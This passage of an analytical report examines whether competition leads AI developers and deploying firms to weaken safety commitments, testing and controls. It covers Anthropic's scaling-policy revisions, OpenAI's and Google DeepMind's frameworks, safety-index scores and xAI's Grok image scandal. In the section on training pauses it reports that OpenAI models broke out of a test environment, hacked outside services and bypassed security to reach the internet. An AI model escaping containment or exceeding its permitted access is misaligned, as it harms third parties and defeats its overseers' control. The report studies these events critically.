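The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it so that the company could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be unconditional. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

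Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that it had finished the latest round three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one.
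- In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

The last change is the most suspicious, because Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect this. That may be right, but a company that had found its original standard too hard to meet would have made the same change at the same time. Anthropic did not mention competitors when explaining any of these three changes.

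Meanwhile, the company's actual safeguards grew stronger. To comply with ASL-3, it developed classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company's commitment had several gaps, but it still led to a control that had not existed before.

### Version 3.0 and the collective-action argument

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It attributes the change to a collective-action problem, in which each company's safety depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it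 likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic withdrew its promise because it feared falling behind later. It was not behind at the time and did not claim to be. The evenly matched firms in Choi and colleagues' model of early release act on a similar fear.

Competition was only part of Anthropic's case. The results of its tests for biological risk had become ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests and the slow ones took so long that a stronger model was available before they finished. The company also thought the US government had lost interest in regulating AI safety. And some of the promised safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a US research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on a scale that goes up to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 unachievable at present, so even a developer without competitors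 could not meet it.

The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff a motive to convince themselves that a model had not quite crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would mean an expensive upgrade or a halt.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the AI could do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
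|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that neither misuse nor theft will make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams to make new weapons worse than past pandemics | Apply protections of the same strength to more kinds of use, and warn policymakers | Make that argument even for well-funded attackers, probably with SL4 security |
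| Sabotage the company or government that relies on it | Report on its models' abilities and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do so |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Keep full records of its AI development, fund ambitious security research and test how its models behave | Make a strong argument covering top state attackers, the developer's own staff and the AI itself |

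The commitment Anthropic most clearly dropped is SL4 security, one step below SL5, which it had promised for more dangerous models under its old policy. SL4 is now a recommendation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Williams and Freund point out that the default has reversed as well. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place instead of the stronger ones.

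### What Anthropic owes when it is ahead

An appendix to the policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

1. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
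2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it does.
3. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment makes a lead a reason for caution, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But the first two commitments leave a gap between them. Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, one careful and one careless. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor is careless. Yet a promise to wait would be most useful in a close race with a careless rival.

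Anthropic has partly addressed this. Since April 2026, the policy has made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, though this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Much also depends on the phrase "highly capable". Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The second test is demanding. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

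Anthropic also decided in July that the second test would not count progress that held steady. If other sources of progress ended and AI made up the difference, the pace would not have doubled, however much the company depended on AI. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace does not suggest.

Other revisions since February have loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic must now share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all regular-clearance staff. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can now demand an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewers.

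### Did Anthropic retreat?

Williams and Freund at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny, and perhaps regulation. Anthropic will cause less alarm if it admits in a report that the risk is high and justifies releasing the model anyway. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

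Defenders of the change stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It kept ASL-3 and added public risk reports every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. These defenders had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and would rather it were honest than left a promise in place that it would not carry out.

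Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, makes a similar defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not follow suit, but accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

This defence is plausible but damaging. If the promise was never likely to hold, outsiders overrated Anthropic's controls for more than two years and should discount similar promises from other developers. It would also mean that less changed in February than the headlines suggested.

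Anthropic partly passes the third of the four tests because it abandoned a control it had promised. It fails the first because it was at the front, and on the second, the gap it feared did not exist yet. Its case fits the view that competition loosens every firm's controls better than the claim that firms relax their controls when they fall behind.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave themselves similar room

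OpenAI openly made its safeguards depend on its competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, judge that adjusting would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer.

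The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful firm. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a comparable system with safeguards worth 3. All three could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. Countrywide's policy of matching any competitor's loan similarly tied its mortgage standards to those of the least careful lender, but it allowed Countrywide to match those standards rather than requiring it to stay above them.

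Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company recommended some safeguards to the industry as a whole because, it said, they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar division a year later.

| Developer | What would allow weaker safeguards | Limits on using it |
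|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A competitor reaches a danger threshold without equivalent protection | It must press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None that are comparably specific |

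These clauses changed what developers promised, but none of them shows that a developer had weakened a safeguard. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, so outsiders can check whether it uses its clause. The timing of OpenAI's change does suggest that competition may have played a part. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at much lower cost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would keep less of a lead than in previous years. OpenAI loosened its framework three months later, when it was still ahead but could see its lead shrinking, which is the situation in which a leader becomes less safe in race models.

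### Less time for testing

The evidence of changed practice is strongest for testing. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time.

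OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain a large reduction in testing time, since an automated test can run overnight, but the explanation is less convincing for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. One person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A week of similar testing would not have been enough to find them.

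In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which may explain why the date mattered.

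Google released an experimental version of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. This is a weaker example, because Google may still have tested the model before releasing it.

OpenAI led the market in both of its cases, so they count against the idea that leaders keep their safety controls in place. Unlike the changes to the frameworks, both cases concern work that OpenAI used to do more slowly. But the evidence comes largely from anonymous accounts, and neither report compares OpenAI with weaker competitors, which may have tested even less.

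### Training runs and releases held back

In 2026 practice began to move the other way, first at OpenAI, after a serious failure. In July some of its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its framework, in its upcoming model Astra.

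OpenAI slowed Astra's release, although Astra had not been involved in the attacks. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI says it also paused training, as reported. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its test environments and expand its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller ones continued. In September OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

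OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to development at the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI acted somewhat earlier than the framework required, when it could not rule that level out, though it continued smaller-scale work. The company introduced a successor to Astra in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so it had held the first Astra back for about three months at most.

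Anthropic followed on 30 November by postponing the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

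These actions would have been hard to predict from the companies' written promises. OpenAI had allowed itself to loosen its safeguards but then stopped some of its training. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then voluntarily delayed a model nine months later. However, that delay of at least six weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old policy had implied.

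OpenAI paused after its models had attacked other companies, just as Uber stopped its road tests after its fatal crash. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can respond to a failure, but it is weaker evidence of whether competition had already weakened the test environment.

### Leading companies ask to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities are advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. It proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China.

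Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, questioned whether the move was a real turning point, since other forces were still pushing for speed. Leading firms that want everyone to slow down may also be acting in their own interest, because a limit that applies equally to all firms tends to keep the leaders in front. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report from the Chinese edition of the technology site InfoQ, quotes a commenter who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting protection before they had to compete with Google, open models and China.

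A company that slows down alone gets no such protection, so the steps each company has taken by itself are better evidence. The companies have gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

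Embedded evaluators are a change in practice that makes developers' promises easier to check, although the evaluators cannot stop a release. They would be well placed to notice a shortened test, for example, which outsiders otherwise learn about from anonymous staff.

The White House has also called for steps like these across the industry through a joint commitment, the Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei nevertheless wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development, presumably because he does not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

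One of those limits concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models without human guidance. Amodei proposes that the law bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If a developer produced a new frontier model every four months and immediately used each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait could lengthen it by 75 percent. Amodei says the shorter wait is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as it is ready.

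OpenAI's proposals are less specific. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for evolving limits on how far AI should surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new level of capability. In a short commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI also published a new framework on 18 November for managing safety throughout a model's life, so its 2025 clause on competitors may not be its latest position.

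Anthropic has kept several of the smaller promises in its February policy. It had launched its security research projects by April, and it published a second risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic set these goals and judged for itself whether it had met them.

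In November, shortly before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic also activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its postponed training run could begin the same month. The 14-day wait won't be properly tested until a new frontier model is ready.

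## AI developers behind the leaders

Six developers of large AI models trail Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: Meta and xAI in the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. All six score worse than the leaders on safety. It is much harder to show that they score worse because they fell behind, and only xAI's case gives that explanation much support.

### How the companies score

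The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For its summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from what the companies had published, and sent each company a 35-question survey. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that people might lose control of), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

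Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They judged companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0, and then averaged the six domain scores.

The earlier scores below come from two Future of Life Institute reports, the *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025).

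| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

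The three companies with the most capable models also have the three best safety scores, with a wide gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. If safety scores were unrelated to capability, the chance of those three companies taking the top three places would be 1 in 84.

Capability rank and safety score match less closely among the companies behind the leaders. The institute chose its companies partly from the rankings of Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. On 11 April 2026 DeepSeek had no model in Arena's top ten, and its safety score is second from the bottom. But DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after that date, so its capability rank may have changed before the reviewers graded it. The six companies behind the leaders often overtake one another, and two or three changes in rank could turn a good match into a poor one. The full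 set of nine companies is also too small to separate the effect of rank from everything else the leaders share, such as having written their safety frameworks early.

### A bad half-year or a good year

Changes over time are a better test, because a company's country and founders usually stay the same while its rank changes. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the leaders' scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. Of the five followers that the institute graded both times, four had larger drops: DeepSeek (0.55), xAI (0.52), Z.ai (0.24) and Alibaba (0.11). The fifth, Meta, improved by 0.22.

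Scores over the whole year from July 2025 don't support the claim about laggards, because those of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta all rose and only xAI's fell. Those seven months seem to support it when taken alone. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55, although it had no published safety framework at either point. Swings that large are probably due largely to what evidence was available. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer in 2026.

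The changes in rank can also be misleading. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but only 0.07 points separated the two companies in December. xAI's half-point loss is large for this index, and Meta's gain is modest.

### Meta improved after it fell behind

Meta's competitive position had worsened well before its score rose. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta evidently thought falling behind would hurt its business. That summer it reorganised its AI research and spent heavily to hire people from its competitors, and it later planned a steep rise in capital spending.

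Yet Meta's safety work became more thorough, at least on paper. By December 2025 the company had a new safety framework, which might lead to fuller disclosure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). The institute's reviewers later credited Meta with more internal and external testing, and with paying outside researchers to look for flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

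Meta also reported that its 2026 model, Muse Spark, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. Meta said its safeguards reduced that risk to moderate or lower. A company intent only on speed would have had little reason to test for this so carefully or to publish the results.

Meta's grade for current harms, however, fell from D+ to D-, and reviewers cited a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. They also criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for backing away from its commitment to pause, as the leaders had also done.

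Law may explain part of the improvement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and European deadlines were approaching. But xAI had to prepare for the same rules, and its score fell. On the published evidence, Meta was behind, wanted badly to catch up, and strengthened most of the practices that the institute grades, which counts against the claim that falling behind pushes firms to relax safety controls.

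### xAI's late documents

Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. xAI joined Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok has always had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but xAI's models have sometimes been close to the most capable available. Grok 4 topped several benchmark rankings when it was released in July 2025.

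xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that frontier developers usually publish alongside a new model, and supplied one in August. It finished its safety framework the same month, about three months after its own deadline. Since xAI was unusually competitive that summer, these delays fit a company rushing to get in front at least as well as one trying to catch up.

The documents xAI did publish leave a lot out. In its report on Grok 4.1, xAI compares the model with others on biology and hacking tests, but the institute found no risk level assigned under xAI's own framework. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in the testing, including a lack of data on whether the model could help automate AI research. The framework does not specify who decides whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold, so reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

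Grok also had two embarrassing failures in 2025. In May, it started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, after xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in posts. The promised checks either were not yet in place or did not work. But xAI wrote the July instruction to change Grok's character, and nothing suggests that doing so saved the company time.

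### Grok's image tool

A much larger failure began in December 2025, when xAI gave all of Grok's users tools for creating and editing images. Users of X, Musk's social media platform, could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in eight days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that almost 30 percent of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them.

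xAI had previously had a weak barrier against this. In August 2025 the image tool belonged to a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Fifteen consumer groups had asked for an investigation even then. By the end of the year, a short text request on X was enough. That is the clearest sign that xAI loosened an existing control instead of merely failing to build one.

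Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, and other governments opened or widened investigations. In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. In a statement, Pennsylvania's attorney general called the misuse "all too predictable" and said xAI should have dealt with it before release. xAI restricted the tools to paying users and later announced limits on editing images of real people.

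In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit fakes on the platform after those steps. Baltimore sued xAI in March (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico followed in November and December. The European Commission is also investigating. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that existing European rules should have helped prevent the scandal, and doubts that new laws will help if regulators fail to enforce the old ones.

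### Did xAI do it to catch up?

In its lawsuit, Virginia calls Grok a "lagging product" and accuses xAI of dropping standard safeguards to win tens of millions of users. This allegation closely matches the claim that firms relax safety controls when they fall behind. Virginia also argues that most major developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images. If so, the leaders did handle this control differently from xAI.

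The tool did bring in users. The Record describes a sudden jump in December, and Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes* reports that Grok was fifth among free apps in Apple's store when California opened its investigation in January.

In Rankin (2026), *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, xAI blames "bad actors" for finding ways to misuse Grok and says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Neither statement explains why xAI released the tool with so few limits.

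A third possibility is that xAI wanted a permissive product from the start. It has advertised Grok since 2023 as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots reject, and its published instructions for the model included "assume good intent". The permissiveness could reflect Musk's views about what chatbots should refuse, or the strategy of a late entrant that needed to set itself apart. These explanations are hard to separate because xAI, like Uber's self-driving unit, was behind from its first day.

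New Mexico's lawsuit may eventually help show whether xAI relaxed Grok's safety controls to catch up with competitors. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company, but its announcement gives no dates for the warnings (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026). An internal message from before December 2025 in which someone at xAI weighed such a warning against Grok's market share would be strong evidence. For now, the claim that xAI did this to catch up rests on the states' allegations, and Virginia and Oregon both drew heavily on press reports.

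The fines may do little to discourage a repeat. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each wilful violation and alleges dozens of images of its residents. If a court counted each image as one violation, a hundred images would cost SpaceX $500,000, a trivial sum for the company. The states also want the company to give up its profits from the images, which could cost it far more.

xAI is still the best example among AI developers of a firm that relaxed a control while it was behind. It trailed in users, it lacked a safeguard that its competitors treated as standard, and it gained users as a result. The second test is the weak point, because no public document from the time shows that its managers feared the gap.

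### DeepSeek and Mistral, which had little to relax

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but no safety framework, and the institute found no published tests of V4's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking. DeepSeek never had these controls, so it has relaxed them only if relaxing includes failing to match its peers. Whether it has failed to match them depends on which companies count as peers, because all three leaders have a framework but none of the three Chinese companies in the index has published one.

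Mistral, which also releases weights, has the lowest score. It has no framework either, it does badly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. The institute first graded Mistral in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether its practices have weakened. Nothing public suggests that either company dropped a planned test to save time.

The leading developers had more restrictions on military use to relax than those behind them, and sometimes relaxed them first. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024, and Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools in February 2025. xAI and Mistral had no such bans to remove when they sought defence work. But in February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the Pentagon using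 its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract as a result.

### Other reasons for low scores

Differences in national law explain some of the gap. Chinese companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments before release and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledges that companies under such rules rely less on voluntary policies, which the index mainly rewards. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, so the law does not replace the tests that DeepSeek left out. Companies under the same laws also score very differently. Z.ai has almost twice DeepSeek's score, and Anthropic has four times xAI's.

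Releasing weights limits some safety controls, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open developers, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. But Mistral can test a model before release as easily as OpenAI can, and has more reason to, since it cannot take the model back. Z.ai and Alibaba also release many of their models' weights, and they score more than twice as high as Mistral on the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates how open companies are about the way they build and use their models. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

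Company size explains little of the difference in safety scores. Meta and Alibaba are among the largest technology companies in the world and score well below Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Founders' views explain the scores better at the extremes. People worried about AI risk started Anthropic, and Mistral's leaders have been the most dismissive of that risk. Musk is an exception, because he has warned of catastrophe for years and supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, yet his company xAI has a failing grade.

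A bigger problem is that the index partly measures what companies disclose. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Much of xAI's fall may therefore reflect less disclosure rather than worse practices. Its grade for current harms was already an F in December 2025, so the image scandal could hardly lower it. Its largest drops were in governance, from D to F, and information sharing, from C to D, in the first edition for which it did not return the survey.

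The gap also narrows when the evidence is closer to what the models do. In the current-harms domain, which relies on safety benchmarks and reported incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models' behaviour directly, out of 100. xAI's Grok 4.20, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat all got 71, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73. But another version of Grok 4.20 got 60. Testing a model's answers can also miss dangers that come from how a company releases the model, such as attaching an image tool to a social network.

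The institute itself campaigns for strict regulation, and several of its reviewers share its fears about advanced AI. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that US AI companies are less regulated than restaurants. The institute describes the index as a counterweight to competitive pressure that may reward profit over safety.

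This probably makes the grades harsher for everyone, and it could favour companies that talk about catastrophe in the same terms as the institute. However, it seems to have little effect on the companies' ranking. The reviewers' beliefs should matter most in the existential-safety domain, but averaging only the other five letter grades leaves every company in the same place except Z.ai and Alibaba, which swap fifth and sixth.

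## Companies that use AI in their own work

Mistral leaves many safety controls to the companies that use its models. There are far more of these deployers than there are AI developers, and no index grades them. They rely mainly on five controls:

- **Human approval.** An employee confirms a decision before it takes effect, as when the imaginary insurer's staff read every claim the system wanted to reject.
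- **Access limits.** An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, can open or change only what its task requires.
- **Code review.** Someone other than the author checks a change to software before the company uses it.
- **Model validation.** People who did not build or buy a system test whether it works well enough for its purpose.
- **Logging.** The company records what the system did, so that staff can trace and undo its mistakes.

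There is some evidence on human approval, access limits and code review, but much less on validation and logging.

### Do firms know that they are behind?

A firm will not hurry to close a gap that it does not know about. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, tested what firms do when they learn that their competitors use more technology than they had thought. They placed an experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of companies with at least 20 employees, and about 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions. It had four steps:

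1. Each firm estimated what share of similar companies used AI or robotics.
2. Half of the firms, chosen at random, then saw the actual share for their industry and size, based on the previous year's survey.
3. All the firms estimated what share of their competitors would use these technologies by 2027.
4. All the firms gave their own plans for 2027.

Firms' first estimates were too low by 24.6 percentage points on average, and 93 percent of firms were at least 2.5 points too low. These numbers come only from firms that did not see the true figure, because some that saw it seem to have gone back and corrected their estimates.

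| Answer about 2027 | Firms without the information | Effect of the information (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors using AI or robotics | 19.3% | +8.1 | below 0.001 |
| Firm plans to use robotics | 37.6% | +6.7 | 0.029 |
| Firm plans to use predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 | 0.515 |
| Firm plans to use generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 | 0.955 |

The information raised plans for robotics by nearly a fifth but hardly changed plans for AI. The AI results are imprecise, though, and don't rule out an increase of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI plans had less room to rise, and that firms were cautious about following competitors who were mostly still experimenting. *Competing in the Dark*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, predicts that the same pressure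 will apply to AI as the technology matures.

Firms may have changed their robotics plans not only for fear of falling behind but also because they saw so many competitors buying robots and concluded that robots were worth buying. Firms with small market shares responded somewhat more strongly than those with large ones, which fits the claim about laggards, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

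The experiment measured plans to adopt technology, so a firm could have responded strongly and kept all its safety controls. Also asking firms whether they would shorten testing or review to adopt sooner would have tested the claim directly. But the underestimates do matter for the second of the four tests. Many firms that trail their competitors probably don't realise how far behind they are, and they cannot be cutting controls to close a gap they haven't noticed.

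### Leaders automate more decisions and report more controls

PwC's *Want ROI from AI?*, the full report behind its 74 percent figure, compares the controls of companies that gain the most from AI with those of other companies. PwC surveyed the 1,217 executives in October and November 2025. About three-quarters of their companies had revenue of at least $1 billion. The table shows the share of companies that reported each item to a large or very large extent.

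| | AI leaders | All others |
|---|---|---|
| AI has increased the number of decisions made without human intervention | 56% | 20% |
| A documented responsible-AI framework guides the company's use of AI | 64% | 39% |
| A governance board sets AI policy and reviews high-risk uses | 63% | 43% |
| Access to data and AI depends on an employee's role | 67% | 51% |
| Up-to-date security protects data, models and infrastructure | 69% | 58% |

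PwC said in a press release that leaders were increasing the number of decisions made without a human at almost three times the rate of their peers. The 2.8 behind that claim is the share of leaders that reported a large increase, 56 percent, divided by the share of peers that did, 20 percent. The survey does not measure a rate, and the ratio does not compare how many decisions each company automated. The question also listed these decisions among the improvements that AI had brought, alongside better customer service and faster product launches.

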